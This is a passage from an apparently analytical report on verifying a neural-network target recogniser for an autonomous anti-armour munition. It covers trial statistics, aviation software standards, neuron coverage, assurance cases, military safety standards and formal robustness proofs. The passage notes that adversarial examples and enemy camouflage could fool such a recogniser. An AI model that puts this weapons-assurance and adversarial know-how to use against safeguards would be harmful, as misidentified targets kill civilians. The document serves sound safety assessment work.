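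The buyer therefore has to ask where the 90 per cent came from. One source could be the supplier's record. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an assessor who knows only that all n of a supplier's earlier products met their requirements. The assessor should put the probability that the next product will meet its requirements at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so reaching 90 per cent would take eight successes out of eight. The products would also have to be alike, and they know of no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

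Confidence that rests on a prior can also be lost after a single error. Salako and Muhammad considered a classifier that makes one error after a long run without any. If the assessor knows whether the error was a false alarm or a missed detection, and has no evidence that each kind of error must occur at some minimum rate, the lowest justifiable confidence drops to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. This happens because the least favourable prior places all the assessor's confidence in the possibility that the classifier never makes that kind of error, and the error rules that possibility out.

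Assuming a tiny minimum rate for each kind of failure could let confidence recover, but in one example this took about 10 trillion more successes, roughly 1,000 times as many as in an analysis that counted failures without recording their kind. Testers who log only "errors" can therefore reach a more optimistic conclusion than the full data would allow. For the munition, the log must at least distinguish false targets from missed targets.

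### Why a retrained model needs a new count

Suppose the munition misidentifies a tractor on trial 1,500. Engineers retrain the recogniser on images of that tractor, and the range completes another 1,495 trials without an error. Those 1,495 trials show only that the retrained model's error rate is below about 0.2 per cent, twice the limit. The supplier says that the only error in 2,995 trials has been fixed, but the first 1,500 trials tested the earlier model.

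*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that, as a general rule, tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the version of the software the claim is about. Littlewood and Strigini explain why tests run before a repair can't support a claim about the repaired version. An attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much less reliable that fault could make the software. They see no way to gain confidence in the fix except to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by it. They also cite evidence that the reliability of some large systems levels off after many repairs, until the next repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

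They were writing about conventional software, but the point applies at least as strongly to a recogniser, because retraining it on one vehicle can change how it labels others. Salako and Muhammad therefore limit their results to the period between significant updates, such as further training or a changed decision threshold.

The range can still run old recordings through the new model in hours and reject the model if it makes errors that the old one did not. But recordings that engineers used for retraining are no longer an independent test, and a recording can't show where the munition would have flown if the model had given a different label. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. If a supplier tried 20 retrained versions that were all exactly at the limit, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass a 2,995-trial test is about 64 per cent.

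Raising the decision threshold without retraining is a simpler change. Any image that scores above 0.9 also scores above 0.8, so a recording with no false targets at a threshold of 0.8 has none at 0.9. Testers would have to measure the detection rate again, because it may have fallen.

An assessor can also keep some of the confidence in the old model after retraining if there is good reason to think that the new one is no worse. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that do this by assuming that the new version is an improvement, which the assessor has to justify separately. Without that justification, the assessor has to restart the count at zero in every condition the buyer tests. At 200 trials a day, an army that retrained the recogniser every six months would never finish the 59,900 trials on the version it was using.

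## The aviation software standard DO-178C applied to a neural network

In flight trials, testers count a munition's errors without examining how its software works. No practical number of trials could show that aircraft software meets the very low failure rates aviation requires, so its makers also collect evidence about how engineers wrote and checked the program. The standard for this evidence is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C. If the same kind of evidence could support a neural network that recognises targets, a buyer might not have to rely so heavily on flying the munition past thousands of protected objects such as tractors.

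### Levels, traces and coverage

DO-178C sets out objectives, activities that can meet them and the evidence that shows they have been met, according to *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Engineers first assign the software a level based on how badly its failure could affect the aircraft. Level A covers failures that could be catastrophic, level B hazardous ones, level C major ones and level D minor ones, while a failure of level E software has no effect on safety. The number of objectives falls from 71 at level A to 26 at level D, and level E has none. In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells applicants to satisfy all the objectives for their software's level.

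Many of the objectives concern requirements. For example, an engineer would turn the rule that the anti-armour munition must not attack outside its box into a software requirement to block any dive at a vehicle outside the box, and then into a detailed requirement to compare the vehicle's two coordinates with the four edges. A programmer would write a few lines of code for that comparison, and a tester would try positions just inside and just outside each edge. The engineer would record the links between these steps in both directions, so that people can find any requirement that has no code and any code that no requirement calls for.

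Structural coverage analysis then checks the tests. Testers write tests from the requirements, run them and measure how much of the code the tests execute. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, classes this analysis as "verification of the verification process". According to its *DO-178C Guidance*, the tests must execute every statement at level C, and at level B they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

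### Three tests for a two-condition rule

MC/DC requires tests of enough combinations of conditions to show that each condition can independently affect the outcome, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*. For example, if the munition may dive only when the recogniser has labelled the vehicle as a listed type and the vehicle is inside the box, the tests must show that each of these two conditions can independently change whether the munition may dive.

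| Test | Listed type? | Inside the box? | Dive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the label, and the outcome changes, so the label can affect the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the box. The remaining combination, with both answers "no", is unnecessary because changing either answer alone would still not produce a dive.

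The weaker kinds of coverage could miss a serious fault here. Suppose the programmer typed "or" where the rule says "and". Test 1 alone executes every statement, and the faulty program passes it. A tester could exercise both outcomes of the decision by adding the case in which both answers are "no", and the program would pass that too. Test 3 would reveal the fault, because the weapon would dive at a tank outside the box.

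MC/DC can also require far fewer tests than checking every combination of conditions. A rule with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so a rule with 30 conditions might need tests for only 31 of its roughly one billion combinations.

### How one image can cover a whole network

The recogniser's code is much simpler than its behaviour. In a common design, each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The program contains one copy of the code for this calculation, runs it for every neuron, and reads the weights from a file.

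In a network with two million neurons, a single image of a tractor gives some neurons a positive sum and others a negative one, so the program takes both branches of its one decision many times. That decision has only one condition, so the image also achieves full MC/DC. Testers might need a few more images to cover the code that handles empty roads or overlapping vehicles. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, write that "100% coverage can be obtained with a single test case". They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would benefit from a workable way to certify networks.

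Suppose someone swapped the labels "tractor" and "tank" in the training data. The retrained network would have different weights but the same code, so the same image would still give 100 per cent coverage. A tester who knew what was in the image would notice the wrong label, but could not detect the error from the coverage figure.

With ordinary software, a coverage report is useful because it shows which code no test executed. According to LDRA, another seller of testing tools, such code may call for new tests, changed requirements or the removal of dead code. If a programmer had added a special rule for vehicles with yellow roofs, tests written from the requirements would probably not execute it, and the report would show the gap. A network could learn the same rule from its training images, but the rule would be spread over weights used in every calculation, so the report would show no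 unexecuted code.

### What carries over from DO-178C

The table sorts the standard's main objectives by how well they fit the munition's recogniser.

| Objective | For ordinary software | For the recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| **Carries over** | | |
| Toolchain | Show that compilers and test tools do not introduce or hide errors | The same, plus the tools that convert the trained network for the munition's processor |
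| Configuration control | Record which files and tools produced each release | The same, plus the weights, data and training settings |
| Timing and memory | Show that the program always finishes in time | The same |
| **Needs a substitute** | | |
| Detailed requirements | State what to do precisely enough for a programmer to code it | Error limits for each class and condition, and requirements for the data |
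| Traceability | Link each requirement to code and tests | Link each version of the model to its data and training run |
| Tests based on requirements | Compare each result with the required answer | Measure error rates on data the developers have not used |
| Robustness tests | Try abnormal inputs, such as an impossible position | Try blur, dust, damaged pixels and unfamiliar vehicles |
| **Loses its meaning** | | |
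| Review of the code against requirements | Read the code to see whether it does what it should | Nobody can read "tank" in the weights |
| Structural coverage | Find logic that the tests missed | One image may execute nearly all the code |
| Removal of dead code | Delete code that no requirement needs | No weight belongs to one requirement |

Everything around the recogniser is ordinary software, including the rule about the box and the logic for aborting a dive, so engineers can apply DO-178C to it in full.

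Timing may be easier to verify for a network than for other software, because a fixed network does almost the same arithmetic whatever is in the image. The toolchain needs more care than usual, because engineers train networks on large computers and often round the weights to fit a small processor. If the threshold for an attack is 0.9, and a tractor scores 0.897 on the training computer but 0.903 on the munition, the rounding has created a false target that no test on the original network would reveal. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants developers to document every such conversion and show that it does not degrade the model.

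The detailed requirements change most. An engineer can trace the box's requirements down to single lines of code, but the recogniser's trace stops at "label these six types of vehicle", because the next level of detail is millions of weights. The data therefore have to serve as a design document. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) makes this point: "If the intelligence is in the data, then so too are the bugs." Three analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, wrote the survey for an exchange between American and British officials.

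Their example was an image-analysis system that learned to tell American from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. They give no reference for it, and similar stories about tanks have circulated for decades without a traceable experiment, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. A reviewer could find such a fault by comparing the lighting in the two sets of pictures, but only if the reviewer thought to check it.

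### Neuron coverage

Researchers have tried to adapt structural coverage to neural networks by counting neurons instead of lines of code, a measure Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons covered. Suppose that in a network of 1,000 neurons, an image of a tank activates 300 and an image of a tractor activates 250, with 100 active for both. Together, the two images cover 450 neurons, or 45 per cent.

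Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of their networks. The inputs executed all of the code but covered fewer than 34 per cent of the neurons, so neuron coverage at least separates a small test set from a thorough one. They then searched for inputs that both activated new neurons and caused disagreement among several networks built for the same task. When networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so no person has to label the input. The search found thousands of errors in networks for driving, image recognition and other tasks.

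The search was also designed to find disagreement, so the experiment does not show that coverage exposed the errors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, arguing that earlier results probably came from the search for inputs that cause errors. In tests on natural inputs, they found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of mistakes it exposed.

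Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a more direct test in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term that rewarded higher neuron coverage to existing methods for generating inputs that fool a network. Test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects. The images in these sets also looked less natural, and the network's predictions for them were more concentrated in a few classes.

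A very small network shows why tests with full neuron coverage can miss an error. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 when it detects a long metal boom, another outputs 1 when it detects a hot engine, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, subtracts 1.5 and labels the vehicle a target if the result is positive. A cold tractor with a boom scores −0.5, and so does a hot tractor without one. Together, these two images activate both neurons and produce no error. But a hot tractor with a boom scores 0.5, so the munition would attack it.

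Other researchers have proposed finer measures that count ranges of output or combinations of neurons, including versions of MC/DC in which one neuron must change the state of another. These would catch the error in the small example. But even a small layer has far too many combinations to test, and nobody knows which of them correspond to situations on a real road. Testers can use low neuron coverage as a sign that their images are too alike, but a buyer has no sound reason to accept a higher error rate or fewer trials in exchange for high coverage.

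### The civil replacements at the end of 2026

EASA has focused mostly on the data and the training process, an approach it calls "learning assurance". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its guidance requires developers to define what data they need, check that the data are complete and correctly labelled, measure the model on independent data that reflect operational conditions, and record how they produced each version. One objective is to quantify a bound on how much worse the model might perform on new data than on the data used to develop it.

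Such bounds exist, but they can be too loose to help. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a bound that uses only the number of independent test images, n. With 95 per cent confidence, the true error rate exceeds the measured rate by no more than:

√(ln 20 ÷ 2n)

Reducing this margin to the munition's limit of 0.1 per cent would require an n of about 1.5 million. For a test without errors, the exact calculation requires an n of only 2,995. Bounds based on the training images and the complexity of the network are usually even looser. All these methods assume that the new images come from the same mix as the old ones, which is the assumption most likely to fail in war. MLEAP, a research project run for EASA, has looked for practical ways to meet the objective.

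EASA's guidance is still not binding. EASA presents the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where a person may be absent during the operation. Comments closed on 12 August. In a paper for a conference of aviation directors in September, EASA (2026) lists a separate proposal for detailed specifications, dated November 2025, which responds to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular fields of aviation.

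SAE International, an American engineering association, and EUROCAE are developing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to succeed DO-178C for learned components. Their joint committee began work in 2019 and first produced SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an analysis of why existing standards were not enough. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments on a first ballot and a target date of June 2026. That date has passed, and the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

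The draft covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and then left unchanged, which would include the munition's recogniser. But it doesn't cover software above level C, and EASA will not at first accept learned components at levels A or B. In aviation, level B is for software whose failure could kill a few passengers, and level A is for software whose failure could kill many. By rough analogy, a munition that may mistake a tractor for a tank belongs at level B, and one that may mistake a full bus for a tank belongs at level A. The civil standards therefore offer no accepted method for a recogniser whose mistakes can kill.

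The committee also left information security and human factors out of the first issue. People seldom try to fool a civil aircraft's camera, but enemy tank crews have good reason to try to fool a targeting system's. The Patriot shootings also showed how much can depend on what operators have learned to believe about a label.

The FAA has instead worked from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its recommendations. Because it replaces a slower conventional algorithm, engineers can presumably calculate a reference answer for almost any input. They can't do this for a targeting network, because no algorithm can supply the right label for every vehicle on a farm road.

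The FAA is also concerned that the joint standard emphasises the development process more than the finished model. The agency wants evidence about the deployed model's error, its confidence, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of its data. This concern is well founded for a weapon, because a supplier could follow every step of a good process and still deliver a recogniser that mislabels 1 per cent of tractors.

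### Standards for road vehicles

Carmakers met the same problem earlier, because a car's camera can misread a scene when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers hazards that arise from the limits of a function working as designed. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as a low sun behind a cyclist. They classify scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous, then try to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. They can redesign the system to deal with a known hazard, but they have to search for the unknown ones.

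In this scheme, the confusion behind the Tornado shooting was a known hazard, because tests had already revealed it. Engineers can use ISO 21448 to organise a search for such hazards, but not to work out how many unknown ones are left.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement among its members than a full standard requires. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (March 2026) describes the subject of ISO/PAS 8800 as safety over the whole life cycle of AI development and deployment. The SAE report contains no mandatory requirements.

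### An assurance case for the munition

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The developer must explain why the evidence supports that conclusion, whereas DO-178C gives every developer the same list of objectives. The best-known method for learned components is AMLAS, the *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. The committee behind ED-324 drew on it.

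AMLAS has six stages, each with its own part of the argument. For the munition, the claims might run as follows:

1. **Scope.** An analysis of the whole weapon shows what the recogniser must do for it to be safe: label six types of armoured vehicle and almost never give those labels to anything else.
2. **Requirements.** Limits such as 0.1 per cent for tractors and 0.05 per cent for buses express that task correctly, and they apply in dust, in darkness and when a hedge hides part of the vehicle.
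3. **Data.** The images are relevant to the operating envelope, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between its conditions. The developers have not seen the images set aside for verification.
4. **Learning.** The developers chose and trained the model for good reasons, and it meets the limits on their own test images.
5. **Verification.** A separate team finds that the model also meets the limits on the images set aside and in flight trials.
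6. **Deployment.** The model performs as well on the munition's processor and camera, and the munition breaks off when it detects that something is wrong.

The claim about data is the weakest. Reviewers can check the scope and the requirements on paper, though they may disagree about the limits. Verification should reveal a poor choice made during learning, and engineers can measure the effect of deployment directly. But the verification results are weak evidence of how the system will perform in a particular district unless the test images and flights represent that district, so a mistake about the data also undermines the verification claim.

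Completeness is especially hard to show. Suppose the army divides the envelope into the 20 conditions used earlier, and the district has 15 models of tractor, each seen from eight directions with three kinds of load. That makes 7,200 combinations. The 59,900 trials in the earlier plan would give each combination about eight, and eight trials without an error show only that the error rate is below about 31 per cent. Testers therefore have to assume that similar combinations give similar results. The list may also leave out combinations that nobody thought of.

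Engineers could support the claim by comparing recent drone images of the district with the training data, or by adding software that detects unfamiliar images. The comparison might reveal an unusual tractor before launch. The detector would be another learned component with its own error rate, and it could miss a tractor that looks like a tank. The case should therefore state the match between the training data and the district as a condition that an officer must check before each operation.

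An assurance case can also fail because its writers set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. A supplier that wants to sell a munition also has a reason to accept weak evidence. Someone independent should challenge the argument, starting with the data.

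### Military practice

American weapons programmes already have a general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity and probability, and an official whose rank depends on the level of risk must accept any that remains. Engineers assess software differently because, according to the standard, the probability that a software function will fail is very hard to predict. They combine the severity of a possible accident with the amount of control the software has, and the result determines how rigorously they must analyse and test it.

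The munition would fall into the strictest class because a wrong attack could kill people, which counts as catastrophic, and the recogniser triggers the dive without anyone's approval. The officer's recall signal might move the software from the "autonomous" to the "semi-autonomous" category, but both lead to the same class when the possible accident is catastrophic. That class requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, and thorough safety testing. Analysing the recogniser's code presents the difficulty already described, because the code contains almost nothing about tanks. However, the standard also requires a decision that engineers cannot make. A named official has to accept the risk to tractor drivers, and can be asked to justify it.

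The UK Ministry of Defence published a directive specifically for AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess the ethical risks of their projects. It also covers specifying, testing and maintaining systems over their whole life, but leaves the error limits and the number of trials to the project team.

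The 2018 IDA survey identified much of this before most of these documents existed. In it, Haugh and colleagues listed ten challenges in testing autonomous systems. One was to find out whether an error began in perception, in reasoning or in the choice of action. Others were to measure how far operators trust a system, to protect it from deliberate deception and to check the training data as strictly as engineers check a simulation. The civil guidance has since turned the checking of training data into detailed objectives. The survey also noted that, apart from work on driverless cars, few research programmes dealt with applications where one kind of error is far more serious than the other. Targeting is such an application, since a weapon may attack a bus or miss a tank.

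Haugh and colleagues also described two approaches that do not depend on inspecting the network. In one, adversarial testing, software searches a simulation for situations where the system performs badly, and testers then try those situations on the real system. An early tool called RAPT worked this way. The search helps find faults, but someone who knows the terrain must judge how likely each situation is. Their example is a weakness that appears only in heavy rain below −40°C, which does not need fixing because rain does not fall at that temperature.

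The other approach, run-time monitoring, adds a simpler program that watches the system in use and intervenes before the system does something forbidden. Engineers can hold the monitor to the full DO-178C standard even if the recogniser cannot meet it. A monitor could reliably enforce the munition's box and time limit, but it would need its own recogniser to stop the munition from diving at a tractor.

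## Formal proof for neural networks: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system

For some small neural networks, a computer can prove that the network gives the right answers, which coverage figures cannot show. Such a proof applies to every input in a stated set, including those nobody tested. The proofs in this section are about the network itself, unlike the proof about the ethical governor's rules, which took symbols such as "military vehicle" as given. Researchers developed many of the methods on ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision.

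### The networks and one of their properties

ACAS Xu's designers originally stored its advice in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this table needed more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table, and an early prototype with 45 networks took up less than 3 megabytes. In simulations reported in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018), a network of this kind also made the system safer and more efficient.

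Each of the 45 networks receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. That network scores five possible advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

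Engineers had tested collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for a network, because a network also produces outputs for every input value between those tested.

One property they wanted to prove was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the drone. In symbols, ρ is the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder and ψ its relative heading (both in radians), and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the drone and the intruder in feet per second. The property covers every input for which:

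1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980, v₂ ≥ 960

For all of these inputs, the score for "clear of conflict" must be higher than at least one of the other four. To prove this, a solver searches for an input within these limits that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. The property holds if the solver shows that no such input exists. If it finds one, engineers can run it through the network and see the error.

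### A network with two neurons

A very small network, adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues, shows how the search works. It has one input x, between −1 and 1, two neurons a and b, and an output y:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

Suppose that an output of 0.5 or more would be a violation. The solver starts with every value at 0 and raises y to 0.5. Since y is the sum of a and b, the solver also raises a to 0.5. But the input to a is still 0, which breaks the neuron's rule, so the solver sets that input, and therefore x, to 0.5. The input to b is then −0.5, so its output of 0 is correct. All the rules now hold, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample.

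Now suppose only an output of 1.5 or more would be a violation. Neither neuron can exceed 1, so y cannot exceed 2, but this bound is too loose to rule out a violation. The solver splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, b is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, a is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every possible x, so y never reaches 1.5 and no violation exists.

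Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons of this kind. Splitting on all of them would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, far too many to check. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows values that violate a neuron's rule, repairs them as in the example, and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on each neuron. Splitting on about 10 per cent of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

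### What the solver found

The table gives the results for five of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Close intruder flying head-on: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all 42 | 8 hours |
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
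| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Large vertical separation, last advisory "weak left": repeat it or advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time | |

The counterexamples in 35 networks were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so the fault was in the property rather than in the networks. The counterexample found when the previous advisory was "weak left" confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had already revealed, and the engineers planned to fix it by retraining. Retraining invalidates a proof, as it does a count of flight trials, but engineers can run the solver again without more flights.

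Solvers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools at the annual competition solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

Even so, the proved properties do not establish that the aircraft avoid each other. In the head-on example, the aircraft close at at least 1,940 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet apart they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the drone only about 22 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are at the same height, avoiding a collision depends on the system's earlier advisories.

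Checking this requires a closed-loop analysis, which follows how each advisory changes the aircraft's positions and therefore the next inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, approximated the system by rounding its states to a grid and worked backwards from collisions. When they could not prove the system safe, they refined the grid until they found collisions that also occurred in the original system. The competition still tests networks on their own, and Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition for complete systems that contain networks.

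### Replacing five numbers with an image

The limits on ACAS Xu's inputs describe real encounters because each input is a physical quantity. The anti-armour munition's recogniser instead receives an image. A 64-by-64-pixel infrared image consists of 4,096 brightness values, none of which alone indicates whether the image shows an ambulance.

An engineer cannot isolate images of ambulances by giving each pixel a lowest and a highest value. An ambulance may be hot or cold, near or far, and anywhere in the frame, so almost any pixel could have almost any value. Limits wide enough to include every ambulance would also include tanks and empty roads. A formula that picked out only the ambulances would itself be a perfect recogniser, and if anyone could write it, the munition could use it in place of the network. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that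 there is no established method for describing mathematically the range of real images a system might encounter.

Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, a property that needs only one image whose label is already known. A network is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same label to every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from that in x by more than a small amount ε:

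|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The main reason for choosing this property is the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network labels correctly until someone makes a small, deliberate change that a person may not notice. Random noise of the same size seldom has this effect, so ordinary tests can miss the weakness. A search can find adversarial examples, but a proof is needed to rule them out because a search may fail to find ones that exist.

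A proof covers an enormous number of images. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value may stay the same or move one step up or down on a scale from 0 to 255, the photograph has about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ versions, all of which would look the same to a person.

### The state of the art in 2026

The leading solvers now use much the same method as the second half of the two-neuron example. They calculate a range for every neuron, layer by layer, and split the problem when the ranges are too wide to give an answer. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, does this on graphics processors. The table shows some of its results on images, with changes in brightness measured on the scale from 0 to 255.

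| Images | Size of network | Change allowed | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyday objects | 138 million weights | Small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Objects in a room, seen by a robot | 0.5 to 7.4 million weights | Camera moves by, for example, 0.01 mm or turns by 0.00025° | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs, mostly hard cases | Seven layers | 1, 2 or 8 steps | 27 | 11 | 22 |
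| Small photographs, transformer networks | About 70,000 weights | 1 step | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | 1 to 15 steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Network size is a poor guide to difficulty, since the solver did best on the largest network. The type of network and the size of the change matter too. The shares also depend on how the proposers chose the problems. For the transformers, they removed images that a simple method could prove and images for which they had already found an adversarial example.

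Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran a trial on complete test sets to select the hard cases, and its results are a better guide to ordinary performance. He gave the solver up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 photographs. A network trained to withstand changes of 2 steps labelled 83.5 per cent of the photographs correctly, but the solver could prove robustness for only 66 per cent. For a similar network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Both networks had been trained to make proofs possible, and the greater protection came with much lower accuracy. Such a loss would be unacceptable in the munition, which needs a detection rate of 95 per cent.

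The traffic-sign results show that a network can score well in ordinary tests and still be easy to fool. The three networks had labelled between 81.5 and 96.5 per cent of German road signs correctly in such tests, yet the solver proved robustness in none of the 45 cases and found a counterexample in 36. The solver checked only three images for each network, so this is weak evidence about road signs in general.

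Solvers can also give wrong answers. Katz and colleagues used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and acknowledged that their checks on rounding did not guarantee a correct result. The 2026 organisers recorded one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth. These counts include cases where a tool failed to supply a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. It may have been better at them, but it had given ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the proposers had removed most of the problems that could have exposed a false proof.

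The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no answers that the organisers judged wrong, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. A buyer cannot assume that a tool with this record will also be right about a new network. It would be safer to require a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

### What robustness adds to the munition's requirement

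If a solver proves that the munition's recogniser keeps the label "bus" when every pixel in an image changes by up to 2 steps, sensor noise within that limit cannot make it label that image a target. This is useful because a single mislabelled frame could trigger a dive. The proof also provides some of the evidence the FAA wants about how sensitive a finished model is to small changes in its input.

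But moving the camera slightly can change pixels by far more than 2 steps. If the edge of a hot engine has a brightness of 200 and the field beside it 50, shifting the image by one pixel changes the values along that edge by 150 steps. The bus looks the same to a person, but the new image is far outside the set that the proof covers. Rain, dust, a different season or a net that an enemy puts over a tank can also change pixels by more than 2 steps.

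A robustness proof also assumes that the original label was right. If the recogniser labels an armoured ambulance "tank", the proof shows only that it makes the same mistake on all nearly identical images. At long range, robustness may be the wrong property to require, because a tank and an ambulance that each fill only a few pixels could differ by so little that demanding the same label for all similar images would force an error on one of them.

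Proofs also do not reduce the number of flight trials needed. Proving robustness around one image from each encounter covers countless variations of that image, but they all show the same tractor, so they do not count as additional trials, just as extra video frames would not.

### Image generators

Some researchers try to supply the missing description of real images with a second neural network that generates images from a few numbers. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applied this approach to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, plus two numbers for other variation in the scene. Joining the generator to the steering network gives one network with four inputs, which a solver can analyze in much the same way as the ACAS Xu networks. The paper reports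 a proof that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting positions.

The proof covers only the images the generator can draw. The researchers proposed a measure of how well a generator reproduces real images, which helps to compare generators but does not show that any of them can draw every real image. For the munition, engineers could train a generator to draw ambulances at different distances, angles and engine temperatures, and then try to prove that the recogniser never labels one "tank". If the training images contained no ambulance under a camouflage net, the generator might never draw one, and the proof would not cover it. As with simulated trials, the proof's value also depends on how realistic the images are.

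### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a stated limit on how wrong the perception software may be under given conditions. Engineers prove that the whole system is safe if the software stays within that limit. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that earlier work used such contracts to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. The perception software is too complex for researchers to prove that it meets the contract, so they check this with data.

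The approach can show where perception needs to be good. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applied it to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. The analysis found conditions under which each could complete its task safely, and could also identify conditions, such as a low sun, that might make the task unsafe.

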